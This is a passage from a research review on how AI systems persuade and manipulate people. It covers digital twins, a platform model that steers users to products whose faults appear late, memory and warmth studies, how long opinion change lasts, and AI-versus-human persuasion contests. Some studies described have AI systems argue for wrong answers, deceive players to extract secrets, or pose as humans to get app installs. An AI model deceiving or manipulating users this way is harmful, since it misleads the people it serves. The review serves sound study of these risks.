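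According to Peng and colleagues, an earlier study reported more impressive results. It built twins of more than 1,000 people from two-hour interviews and reported that the twins predicted people's answers 85% as accurately as the people matched their own answers when asked again. But it tested the twins on well-known surveys and experiments that the language model may have encountered in training. In the first test of the twins that Peng and colleagues used, the twins reproduced only about half of the experimental effects that researchers had found in people. A persuader using twins to choose between messages would need them to predict such effects correctly.

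Twins are also a poor substitute for pooled data. Peng and colleagues calculate that the twins' average answer was about as accurate as the average from ten real people, and a company with a million users can ask far more people than that.

None of these projects used Centaur or a digital twin to find something that then influenced real people. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) comes closest. Its AI agents developed theories from 50 experiments on participants simulated by Centaur, and the theories could also predict choices in human experiments. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) proposes simulating particular kinds of people, such as a 30-year-old with strong obsessive-compulsive traits, and checking the simulation against human data. An adversary could use such a simulation to look for approaches that work on people with a particular weakness, but how well this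 worked would depend on how accurate the simulation was.

### Products whose faults appear late

A platform can also steer people by choosing which products to offer them, without arguing with them or rewarding them. *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2025) analyses this mathematically, and an earlier version, *A Model of Behavioral Manipulation* (2023), sets out the model in detail.

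Products in the model are either good or bad, and users learn which only by using them. Only bad products produce bad news, and they always do eventually. But a bad product may start out glossy, meaning that an attractive design or a delayed cost hides its faults for a while. Users know that some bad products are glossy, but only the platform knows which ones, because it has seen how similar users reacted.

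Suppose the loan assistant recommends budgeting services, each worth £10 a month to the man if it is good and nothing if it is bad. Half are good, and half of the bad ones are glossy. In any month, a bad service without gloss has a 40% chance of revealing its faults. A bad service therefore has an 80% chance of getting through the first month without bad news (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6), if the gloss lasts that long. If the man hears no bad news, Bayes' rule gives his new belief that the service is good:

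0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.56

He is already allowing for gloss. If he thought gloss didn't exist, the same quiet month would raise his belief to 0.63. In continuous time, his belief μ rises at the following rate as long as no bad news arrives:

dμ/dt = μ(1 − μ)(1 − λ)γ

Here λ is the probability that a bad product is still glossy, and γ is the rate at which a bad product without gloss produces bad news. When gloss is likely, his belief rises more slowly because the lack of bad news is weaker evidence.

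The platform charges what the man thinks the service is worth, which is £5 in the first month and £5.56 in the second. A glossy service is always bad, so he gets nothing for his money. A service that isn't glossy has a two-thirds chance of being good, so in the first month he pays £5 for something worth £6.67 on average. Without data on gloss, the platform couldn't tell the two kinds apart and would offer both, and his gains and losses would cancel out on average. With the data, he gains or loses depending on which kind the platform prefers to offer.

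If gloss lasts a long time, the platform prefers the glossy service because it can count on charging £5.56 next month. A service without gloss has a 13% chance of producing bad news first, which reduces the expected price to £4.82. If gloss fades within days, the glossy service will soon have a 40% chance of producing bad news each month. The platform then earns more by steering him towards a service without gloss, which also benefits him. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that the data increase the platform's profit in both cases, but help users only when gloss fades fast enough and harm them when it lasts long enough.

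A larger choice of products makes lasting gloss more harmful. In this example, a quarter of all services are glossy, so a platform with two services has a 44% chance of having at least one glossy service, and a platform with ten has a 94% chance. The proof assumes that users initially consider the products about equally good, so the platform gives up little on price by promoting a glossy one.

### A rival, an adviser and a suspicious user

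The user in this model is good at statistics but naive about the platform, and never asks why it is recommending a particular product. If users did ask, the result could change completely. In one possible outcome that Acemoglu and colleagues describe, users treat any recommendation other than the product they already rate highest as a sign of manipulation. The platform then can't use its data either to exploit them or to help them. Similarly, a user who distrusts everything an AI assistant recommends would miss its good advice.

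The model has only one platform, and Acemoglu and colleagues leave competition to future work. A rival would probably force prices down, but the man might still end up with the bad service, perhaps for £1 instead of £5. At first he couldn't tell it from the others, and after two months without bad news he would think more highly of it than of a rival's service he had never tried.

An independent adviser who could identify the glossy services would protect him better, because he would then know they were bad. Even an adviser who only passed on other customers' complaints would help. The man would learn sooner that a service was bad, as if its gloss had faded faster, and this could make honest recommendations more profitable for the platform. Neither adviser would help him if he consulted only the assistant.

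The model suggests where to look for harm, though it doesn't show how long gloss lasts in real markets. Users will probably notice within weeks if a budgeting app miscalculates bills, but the faults of a pension plan may take decades to appear. Experiments that measure opinions right after a conversation would miss harm that appears later, because the user is still satisfied at that point.

### Making predictions come true

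Companies normally improve a prediction of what users will do by collecting more data or building a better model. Shmueli and Tafti (2020), in *How to "Improve" Prediction Using Behavior Modification*, point out that a platform can also push users towards the behaviour it predicted. The prediction error is the actual outcome minus the predicted one, so moving the outcome closer to the prediction also reduces the error.

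Suppose a company predicts that 1,000 of its users will take out a loan, and 700 of them would do so if left alone. If it shows all 1,000 a series of loan offers and 800 borrow, its prediction becomes 80% accurate instead of 70%, although it knows no more about them. Shmueli and Tafti give the more disturbing example of an app maker that wants to reduce stress and buys predictions of which users are at high risk of it. The platform selling the predictions could make them more accurate by causing stress in those users.

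They don't present evidence that any platform does this deliberately. But a reinforcement learning system that both predicts and influences behaviour could learn to do it without anyone intending it, if the system is rewarded for accuracy. A model's success at predicting a platform's users is therefore weak evidence that it understands them. The company could test whether it does by checking its predictions on a random group of users whom the system doesn't influence.

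## Memory, repeated contact and how long effects last

Most persuasion experiments last a few minutes, but people use the same assistant or companion app for months. In theory, long use could increase its influence in steps. The assistant remembers the man with the broken boiler and speaks to him warmly, so he feels close to it and tells it more. Its advice then fits him better, so he trusts it, stops checking what it tells him, and finally borrows because it recommends borrowing. The early steps come from social penetration theory, which holds that people grow closer by revealing more about themselves.

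Every step in such a chain can be real and the final effect still small. Suppose that memory raises closeness by half a standard deviation, and that disclosure, trust, reliance and influence each rise by half as much as the step before. Influence then rises by only 0.03 standard deviations, or less than 1 point on an opinion scale with a standard deviation of 25. Warmth or memory could also affect influence directly, so researchers need to measure influence itself as well as the steps leading to it.

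### Five days of relationship advice

Google DeepMind tested several of these steps in September 2026. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. They discussed their relationships with other people, such as how to set boundaries. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a chatbot with no personal information, one with summaries of their earlier conversations, or one with a profile based on a survey the person had filled in beforehand.

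People noticed the personalisation but didn't feel measurably closer to the personalised chatbots. Closeness averaged 4.16 without personalisation, 4.18 with memory and 4.22 with the profile. It rose by 0.15 points per session, or about 0.6 points from the first day to the last, with no measurable difference between groups in the rate of increase. Perceived usefulness and competence each rose by 0.14 points per session. Repeated contact is the most likely cause, but there was no comparison group without conversations. The rise could also partly reflect the daily change of topic, or people who liked the chatbot less dropping out.

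Participants in all three groups said that their conversations became more intimate, again with no measurable difference between groups. Memory may have slightly increased how much they disclosed in their messages. The number of personal disclosures rose by 0.16 per session without personalisation and by 0.25 with memory. Over the five days, the number averaged 3.04 without personalisation and 3.34 with memory, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052).

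Personalisation initially made people less willing to take advice. After the first session, willingness was 0.34 points lower with memory and 0.39 points lower with the profile than without either (0.35 and 0.41 standard deviations). Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may resent a chatbot that seems to know them too soon, although the memory chatbot had nothing to remember on the first day. They acknowledge that the instructions on how to personalise, which the memory and profile chatbots shared, may explain the difference. Willingness then rose by 0.08 points per session without personalisation and by 0.13 with the profile, so the gap between these two groups had roughly halved by the fifth day.

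After the last conversation, participants did a task unrelated to relationships, finding new uses for a household item. The chatbot offered suggestions, some of them impossible. Participants believed that their bonus depended partly on giving plausible answers. People with the memory chatbot accepted 0.12 more impossible suggestions than those without personalisation, and people with the profile chatbot accepted 0.17 more. Both differences were well within the range of chance. The memory group also accepted more of the plausible suggestions, by 0.48 (p = 0.027), but accepting good suggestions is not over-reliance, and this result was exploratory and not corrected for multiple comparisons.

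The conversations may also have affected whom people would turn to for advice. After five days, people in the memory group and the group without personalisation were less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts than before. The profile group showed no such drop for friends and experts. If the drop is real and lasts, an assistant could gain influence without better arguments, because the man with the boiler would be less likely to ask his brother about the loan.

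### A month with warmer and colder chatbots

Warmth had larger effects than memory in a longer British trial. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its user. They used a steering vector, a set of numbers added to a model's internal activity while it writes. Adding the vector to Llama 3.1 made it friendlier and more inclined to express emotions and claim lived experience, while subtracting it made the model cold and formal. They made five versions, with strengths from −1 to +1, where 0 was the unmodified model.

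In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults talked to one version of a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomised whether people discussed personal matters or UK policy, and whether the chatbot could use their earlier conversations. In a second trial, another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

The table shows differences in points. Where people answered repeatedly, the figures are averages over the month. "Warm" combines the versions with positive strengths, and "cold" combines those with negative strengths.

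| Measure | Warm minus cold | Personal topics minus policy |
|---|---|---|
| Found the chatbot engaging | +7.4 | +0.6 (not significant) |
| Felt understood | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Relied on it | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Felt comfortable disclosing | +2.5 | +6.7 |
| Saw it as a friend rather than a tool | +14.5 | +5.7 |
| Felt that AI seems conscious | +11.0 | +5.4 |
| Wanted AI companionship in future | +5.8 | +7.5 |

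The 14.5-point shift towards "friend" is one of the largest effects in the study, although on average people still saw the chatbot as more of a tool. Comparing warm versions with cold ones also exaggerates the difference between a companion and an ordinary assistant, because Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was already on the warm side, with a strength of 0.28.

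Engagement, attachment and the tendency to see the chatbot as a friend all peaked at a warmth strength of about 0.5 and were lower at 1. A company that trained its chatbot on these reactions would therefore probably stop short of the warmest version.

Attachment and enjoyment moved in different directions over the month. People found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. Sadness when the conversations ended was 6 points higher with the warm versions and increased in all groups, mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access. At the end, 44% chose to spend extra time saying goodbye. The odds of doing so were about twice as high as after a single conversation, though the researchers had not randomly assigned people between the two trials.

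The 8.6-point difference in reliance between topics does not necessarily mean greater trust. The questions covered wanting to discuss problems with the chatbot between sessions and acting on its advice, and someone who has spent a month discussing railway policy has less personal advice to act on.

After a month, people who had talked to the warm versions also scored 4.9 points higher than those who had talked to the cold versions on questions about whether AI really is conscious and can feel emotions, pleasure and pain. Even then, most people did not believe that AI is conscious. After a single conversation, the difference was 0.9 points and not significant. The warm versions expressed emotions and claimed experiences, so some people may have believed what they said. This is a form of influence, but it doesn't show that warmth would make people easier to persuade about things other than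 the chatbot, such as a loan.

Memory had few effects of its own. It moved people 3 points towards seeing the chatbot as a friend and raised their ratings of how conscious AI seems by 4.5 points, but it did not measurably change how engaging, likeable or helpful they found the chatbot. People did notice the difference, rating the chatbot's memory at 83.6 out of 100 when it had one and 33.0 when it did not. Even without memory, the warm versions seemed 13 points more personalised than the cold ones, so a friendly tone can apparently create some of the impression that the chatbot knows the user.

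### People who already have a companion

Neither trial selected participants for already having an AI companion. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) surveyed 303 users of Replika and Character.ai in *How AI Companionship Develops*. People who saw their companion as more able to think, plan and act tended to feel more of a social bond with it. Those who felt such a bond engaged with it more and disclosed more to it, and they in turn reported stronger attachment and dependence.

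This matches the first half of the proposed chain, but the survey measured everything at the same time. The researchers tested 840 paths through their measures, and almost all were significant except those that ran through the sentiment of people's disclosures. A simpler explanation for so many significant paths is that enthusiastic users give high answers to every question. Reversing the order of the two middle steps made about half of the paths non-significant, which is only modest support for the proposed order.

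Next, 110 of these users talked once a week for four weeks to a plain chatbot based on GPT-4.1 that remembered their earlier sessions. People's opinions of their own companion predicted their opinions of the new chatbot, and the two sets of opinions became more alike from the third week. Trust in one AI system might therefore carry over to another. But only 84 people completed the fourth week, and there was no comparison group.

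### Whether trust makes people easier to persuade

Closeness and disclosure matter here only if they lead to more influence. In *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026), people who felt one point closer to a chatbot donated about €1.00 more. Generous people may feel close to a chatbot more easily, so the closeness may not have caused the larger donations.

The flood-budget experiment by Yazan and colleagues, which randomised the assistant's warmth, gives the theory less support. Warmth did not measurably raise trust, and trust did not explain warmth's effect on persuasion. People who trusted the assistant's competence more moved further towards its view, but those who felt more emotional trust moved less. The researchers measured trust after people had decided, so persuasion may have produced the trust instead of the other way round.

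Trust can also come from an assistant's record of being right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in a single session. People answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. The researchers then measured how persuasive it was in the fifth.

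A good record made people more likely to follow an assistant only when they learned the correct answer after each conversation. With this feedback, people followed the helpful assistant 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without it, they followed the helpful one 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48%, and the assistants' records made no reliable difference. Trust also started high and fell when people saw mistakes, rather than growing as the helpful assistant built a good record. Long use without visible mistakes may therefore preserve people's initial trust more than it increases it.

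People may use the same assistant for spreadsheets, where they notice errors at once, and for advice on loans, where a mistake may not become clear for years. If trust earned on spreadsheets carried over to loans, the assistant would have the most influence on the decisions its user is least able to check. Jones and colleagues did not test whether trust carries over in this way, because their fifth question was of the same kind as the first four.

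### How long a change of opinion lasts

In Hackenburg and colleagues' first British experiment on political conversation, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the longest follow-up, in which 2,782 people were surveyed again 5 to 10 months after conversations about UK policy. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4 and was no longer detectable.

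These results suggest that changes in opinion do not fade at a steady rate. If an effect shrank to 40% of its size every month, less than 0.1% would be left after ten months, but about 14% of the AI's effect remained. Most of the change probably disappears within weeks, while a small part lasts much longer. The two studies used different models and issues, so this is only a rough inference.

Effects on behaviour may not last as long. In the 2026 study, talking to an AI also made people donate more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave them another £1 and could no longer detect an effect. But persistence matters less when a single decision is binding. If the man signs the loan tonight, he will still owe the money if he changes his mind by morning.

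In a small experiment in Hong Kong, people's moral judgements were still shifted two weeks after they talked to a chatbot. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people rated how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting an underperforming relative. The chatbot then tried to lower ratings above the midpoint of a nine-point scale and raise those below it. Among the 47 people who returned after 14 to 16 days, ratings of acts the chatbot had defended fell from 7.48 to 6.98 just after the conversation and were 6.81 at the follow-up. Ratings of acts it had condemned rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then 4.67, though only 26 people had any acts in this group.

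Teng and colleagues describe the effect as growing stronger over the two weeks, but ratings at the follow-up did not differ significantly from those just after the conversation. Regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme ratings to be less extreme the second time, could also have contributed to the effect, because the chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle, where extreme ones would drift anyway. The comparison conversations were a weak check on this because the acts in them started near the middle, with an average rating of about 5.6. The researchers report that additional analyses ruled out regression to the mean.

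*General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports that talking to an AI raised people's intellectual humility by 0.19 points relative to a control group, and that the difference was the same 14 days later. The effects of encouraging people to reflect on how they think may last longer than those of arguing for a policy, perhaps because people hear fewer opposing arguments afterwards.

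These follow-ups all measured the lasting effects of brief contact, but an assistant can return to a subject every week. Ten conversations would have a lasting effect of 19 points if each added another 1.9, but only 1.9 points if later conversations just restored what had faded. Repeating the same arguments probably has diminishing returns, but an assistant could also make new ones.

*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) provides data that could help trace this process. In the study, 770 Italian adults discussed the same topic with the same model in four weekly conversations, and reported after each one how much their views had changed. Everyone talked to a model, so the data cannot separate the model's influence from other changes over the month. The 770 were also the most persistent of the 2,644 people who had registered.

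### The missing experiment

No randomised study appears to have built a relationship between people and an AI system and then measured whether that relationship made them easier to persuade on an unrelated matter. Jones and colleagues write that nobody had systematically investigated how repeated interaction affects reliance on language models. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) call for research on whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effects of persuasion.

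The DeepMind household-item task comes closest to this design. It followed five days of personal conversation and was unrelated to what people had discussed, but participants had no opinion to change and all had the same amount of contact. Other experiments include only part of the design. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) had people use Replika for three weeks but measured their social health and relationships. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) tested an icebreaker chat before an AI tried to improve 480 people's eating habits. Attitudes changed most when the icebreaker was combined with a second AI agent that appeared to be persuaded, but the chat lasted only a few minutes, too short to form a relationship.

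A decisive study would randomly assign people to three groups. For a month, one group would talk to a warm assistant with memory, another would talk to a neutral assistant without memory, and the third would have no contact with an assistant. Everyone would then discuss a subject kept out of the earlier conversations, such as a choice between two savings plans, with an assistant arguing for a randomly chosen side. Half of each of the first two groups would talk to the assistant they knew, and the other half to an unfamiliar one using the same arguments. This would separate the effect of trusting a particular assistant from the effect of being used to AI in general.

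The researchers would also need to switch off the familiar assistant's memory in a random half of its final conversations. If it still persuaded more people than the unfamiliar assistant with its memory off, the relationship itself would explain the advantage. If the advantage appeared only with memory on, the stored information would explain it. The researchers should measure a choice with real money at stake as well as opinions, and contact participants again several months later.

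Such a study is feasible. If opinions have a standard deviation of 15 points after accounting for initial opinions, about 880 people in each of the two groups being compared would give an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point advantage for the familiar assistant. Including all its groups, the study would be somewhat larger than the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues. Detecting a 0.5-point advantage, about the benefit from basic personal data in political conversations, would take about 14,000 people per group. An AI company could recruit that many from its own users, but would have to tell them afterwards that an assistant they had come to trust had been trying to influence them.

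## AI systems compared with human persuaders

Studies up to the spring of 2025 found, on average, no difference in how persuasive AI systems and people were. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 estimates from 7 studies with 17,422 participants. The pooled estimate was a Hedges' g of 0.02 in favour of AI (95% interval −0.05 to 0.09). Hedges' g is a difference in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. On an opinion scale with a standard deviation of 25 points, the estimate equals half a point, with an interval from about −1.2 to 2.3 points.

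The studies' estimates varied a good deal, and about 76% of that variation reflects real differences rather than chance. Five of the 12 estimates are for GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and seven of the 12 come from experiments in which people read a single message instead of having a conversation. Hölbling and colleagues fitted a statistical model that included the AI system, the format and the subject, which accounted for 82% of the differences between studies. Its results suggest that AI does better in conversation. But the model estimated six numbers from only 12 results, and its estimates put GPT-3 above GPT-4 in persuasiveness, so it probably fitted a lot of noise.

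A check for small-study bias also found that small studies gave systematically different results from large ones (p = 0.018), which can happen when researchers publish small studies only if the results are striking. A second check, which estimates how many studies are missing, found none. Neither check is very reliable with so few estimates.

Only one of the seven studies in the meta-analysis personalised its messages, so the meta-analysis can't show whether personal data give AI systems an advantage over people. In that study, a set of debates by Salvi and colleagues, GPT-4 without personal data did not significantly outperform human opponents.

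### Crowdworkers with money at stake

Human persuaders who are paid a flat fee may not try very hard. One of the seven studies, *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Lee and colleagues, 2025), paid its persuaders for success. The current version, *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), adds a second AI model and has a more guarded title.

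In the main experiment, 888 people took a quiz and another 354 acted as persuaders. Each quiz had ten two-choice questions on general knowledge, common illusions and future events. A fifth of the quiz takers worked alone. The others chatted about every question with either a human persuader or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers earned money for right answers, and human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they were arguing for. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a human or an AI and might not be helpful.

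People chose Claude's answer 67.5% of the time and a human persuader's answer 59.9% of the time. Many of them would have chosen that answer anyway, so comparing them with people who worked alone better shows how much the persuaders influenced them. The table shows the percentage of questions that people got right.

| Persuader | Argued for the right answer | Argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
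| None | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| Human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude | 82.4% | 55.1% |

Claude raised accuracy by about 12 percentage points when it argued for right answers and lowered it by about 15 when it argued for wrong ones, compared with 8 points in each direction for human persuaders. People who worked alone got 70% right, so a truthful persuader could add at most 30 points, while a deceptive one could take away up to 70. Relative to these limits, Claude was more effective when it argued for the right answer, achieving 41% of the possible gain, compared with 22% of the possible loss when it argued for the wrong one.

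Claude's lead over human persuaders shrank during the quiz. It started at about 13 points and fell by about 1 point per question, which would leave about 4 points by the tenth. Human persuaders were equally persuasive throughout. Claude lost influence mainly on questions where it argued for the wrong answer. After people had stayed at least 80% sure of the right answer while Claude argued against it, they followed Claude 60.5% of the time instead of 72.6%. The same experience with a human persuader made almost no difference. This fits the finding by Jones and colleagues that people start out trusting an AI assistant and lose trust when they see it make mistakes. A company that wants lasting influence over its users therefore has good reason to keep its assistant accurate about anything they can check.

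The second model, DeepSeek v3, beat human persuaders only when it argued for wrong answers, by 34.7% to 28.2%. This comparison is weaker because Liu and colleagues reused the human persuaders from the first experiment instead of assigning new people at random.

### Debating champions and professional fundraisers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, by Hackenburg and colleagues, tested AI models against human persuaders who were much more skilled than crowdworkers paid for success. Members of the public rated their agreement with one of ten UK policies, discussed it by text with a human or an AI model without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. The models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Half of the conversations lasted more than 14 minutes. The table gives effects in points on a 100-point scale, relative to people who had a non-political chat.

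| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Humans' effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random crowdworkers | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |

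The tournament winners were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 crowdworkers who had competed over four rounds. Every debater had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters also chose the policies, and the best performer in each skilled group won £1,000. The typical canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations for various causes. Still, no individual persuader in the first four groups had an estimated effect above the AI average. Of the people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group.

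These leads are far larger than the meta-analysis average of 0.02 standard deviations. If the standard deviation is 25 points, they would be between 0.16 and 0.33 standard deviations. The models were newer, every contest was a conversation, and the researchers had told the models to argue with facts, the instruction that had worked best in the earlier British experiments.

Coaching did not clearly improve the debaters' results. They could practise against the AI, read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims, but their 1-point gain could have been due to chance. How much of the gap coaching closed is also unclear, because the AI's lead over the uncoached debaters was 4.6 points in one of the paper's analyses and 6.0 in another.

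The AI's lead was even larger in fundraising. Eighteen canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years fundraising for Save the Children competed against Claude Opus 4.6 to get people to donate part of a £1 bonus to the charity. The canvassers raised the average donation by about 7p, and Claude raised it by about 21p.

But the format favored the AI, because the human persuaders had to type, at a few dozen words a minute, whereas canvassers usually talk to people face to face. The software also stopped them from pasting in prepared text or typing while they waited for a reply. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better. They also didn't test political consultants, whose main skill is choosing messages and audiences rather than chatting with voters, so a fair test of a consultant would compare whole campaigns.

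### Where the lead comes from

The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in less than a second. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. To find out how much length and speed mattered, the researchers made some of the AI models write replies of about 55 words and wait 92 seconds before sending them. These models' lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6).

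This experiment is the best evidence on why AI systems are more persuasive than humans, and it suggests that the models were not better at arguing, sentence for sentence. The slowed models may have been slightly worse, since they used roughly a quarter more words to achieve the same effect as the coached debaters. Their conversations averaged 6.4 turns, compared with 4.7 for the debaters. The experiment changed speed and length together, so it doesn't show whether people were persuaded by the length of the replies or by their speed.

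Hackenburg and colleagues think persuasiveness depends on the number of factual claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims, measured on a scale where each doubling counts the same, accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Counting only accurate claims predicted persuasion less well. People also couldn't tell who was misleading them, since the share of a partner's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that the partner had made things up.

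This explanation does not fit the comparison between the debaters and the restricted AI well. The debaters made 54% more claims after coaching, an increase of about 1.6 per conversation, so they must have then made between 4 and 5. The restricted AI made about 12 and was no more persuasive. If claims worked the same way for both, the figures for the two versions of the AI imply that it should have led by about 3.6 points. Each of the debaters' claims was apparently more persuasive, perhaps because they chose better ones or left people time to think about them.

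A confident tone may also help explain why AI models were more persuasive than humans. In the quiz, Liu and colleagues found that words such as "absolutely" and "completely" statistically explained part of Claude's lead. Claude also wrote more, about 70 words per question compared with about 14 for the humans. But in the policy conversations, the AI models used fewer such confident words than the human persuaders, so confident language can't be the general reason.

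Patience explains little in these experiments, because the human persuaders did not become less effective over successive conversations. It might matter more in a relationship lasting months. The experiments didn't measure cost, but the fees give some idea of it. At £140 an hour, a typical ten-minute conversation with a canvasser cost about £23 and raised 7p. The £1 limit means these figures are not a useful guide to fundraising, but the hourly fee alone is far more than an AI system's replies would cost.

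Stored personal data can't explain the lead, because both the human and AI persuaders were talking to strangers. In the earlier British experiments, basic personal data added 0.43 points to a conversation's effect, about a tenth of the AI's smallest lead over the human groups here. Pooled data may have contributed more, since the instruction to argue with facts came from those experiments, where it added 2.29 points. The models and issues were different, so that figure is only a rough guide, but an effect of that size could be a substantial part of a lead of 4 to 8 points. The coached debaters could read the same instruction but couldn't type fast enough to follow it as the AI did.

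### Advice from an AI with nothing to sell

An AI system that writes more doesn't automatically have more influence. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. The advisers had no instruction to favour keeping or donating the money.

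ChatGPT wrote 525 words per conversation and the human advisers 65. Participants rated ChatGPT as more trustworthy and its advice as more convincing, both by about 0.9 standard deviations. Yet they planned to donate £25.80 on average after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to a human adviser and £30.40 without advice, and chance could explain these differences. Based on the test statistics, the true average after ChatGPT's advice could be anywhere from about £8 lower to £3 higher than after human advice.

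This is consistent with the fundraising experiment, in which Claude was trying to raise donations. When ChatGPT and the human advisers suggested an amount, they suggested almost the same on average (£36.70 and £35.90), so neither had much reason to move people further than the other. ChatGPT also affirmed what the person wanted to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. The result shows that ratings are a poor measure of influence, because a company that asked its users how convincing they found its assistant would have predicted a large effect on their decisions.

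### Getting people to give away secrets

An assistant that can get people to talk about themselves can collect the data that personalisation needs. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk for the research organisation FAR.AI, Gausen (2025) described games that the UK's AI Security Institute ran with 16,000 people. Players had a financial reason not to share information if their partner was an AI, and the AI systems tried to obtain it by deception. Gausen reported that the systems were better than humans at extracting the information.

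The talk gave no effect sizes and did not describe the human players' skill or experience, so the size of the advantage is unknown. The result could also reflect either skill at asking questions or an ability to pass for a human, which would have given the players no reason to hold back. Only skill at asking questions would help an assistant whose users know it is an AI. People guarding a secret in a game also behave differently from a user who tells an assistant about an overdraft to get help with it.

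### Friends, doctors and spouses

The human persuaders in all these experiments were strangers, so they didn't have the personal knowledge or trust that a brother or spouse has. A spouse can also raise the subject again later. A doctor has a patient's records, experience with many similar patients and professional standing. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that messages between people who know each other can be unusually effective, and that AI's advantage over strangers may not hold against people the listener already trusts.

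The closest study to a comparison involving a relationship is very small. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) had 22 people chat every day for a week with two partners, one human and one AI, both of whom they believed to be human. On the last day, both partners asked them to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of them and the human partner 18%, a gap of about six people. Participants also trusted the AI more and sent it most of their messages, and some described it as a good listener. But the two partners recommended different apps, which could explain some of the gap. The human partners were also university recruits with six hours of training who chatted as part of their job, so we can learn little from this one-week study about how an AI compares with a friend of ten years.

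A better experiment would recruit pairs of friends and ask one of each pair to persuade the other by text. Some persuaders would write under their own names and others would pose as strangers. Three more groups would talk to a real stranger, an AI with access to their chat history, or the same AI without it. The gap between named and disguised friends would measure the effect of trust, and the gap between disguised friends and real strangers would measure the effect of the persuader knowing the person. Comparing the two AI groups would show how much access to the chat history changes the AI's persuasiveness. By the earlier calculation, each group would need about 880 people to reliably detect a 2-point difference.

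Even this design would probably underestimate how persuasive friends are. Friends have often discussed important subjects already, so much of their influence would have shaped the person's opinion before the experiment began. The person would also recognize some friends by how they write. A friend who privately thinks the loan is a bad idea may argue for it half-heartedly, whatever the researchers pay, whereas the AI models in these experiments argued for whichever side they were given.

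## From experiments to everyday use

In nearly all the experiments so far, researchers recruited people and paid them to talk to a chatbot or read its messages. In everyday use, people choose whether to listen, and a persuader can't influence them without first getting their attention.

### Getting people to listen

In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) accepts that chatbots can change minds but considers it harder to get people's attention, and harder still to shift opinions they already hold. Simon's earlier article, *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy*, argued that people are sceptical of political messages in general and find reasons to discount sources they dislike. Simon expects them to treat chatbots the same way.

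The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier took a similar position in an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, before the large experiments on AI conversation. He argued that people are hard to fool because they practise "open vigilance". They compare what they hear with what they already believe and consider whether the source deserves trust, and this checking lets them learn from others safely. When they suspect a trick, they mostly keep the opinion they had. Mercier said another thousand articles on a subject would make no difference, because nobody would read them. He also said he knew little about language models.

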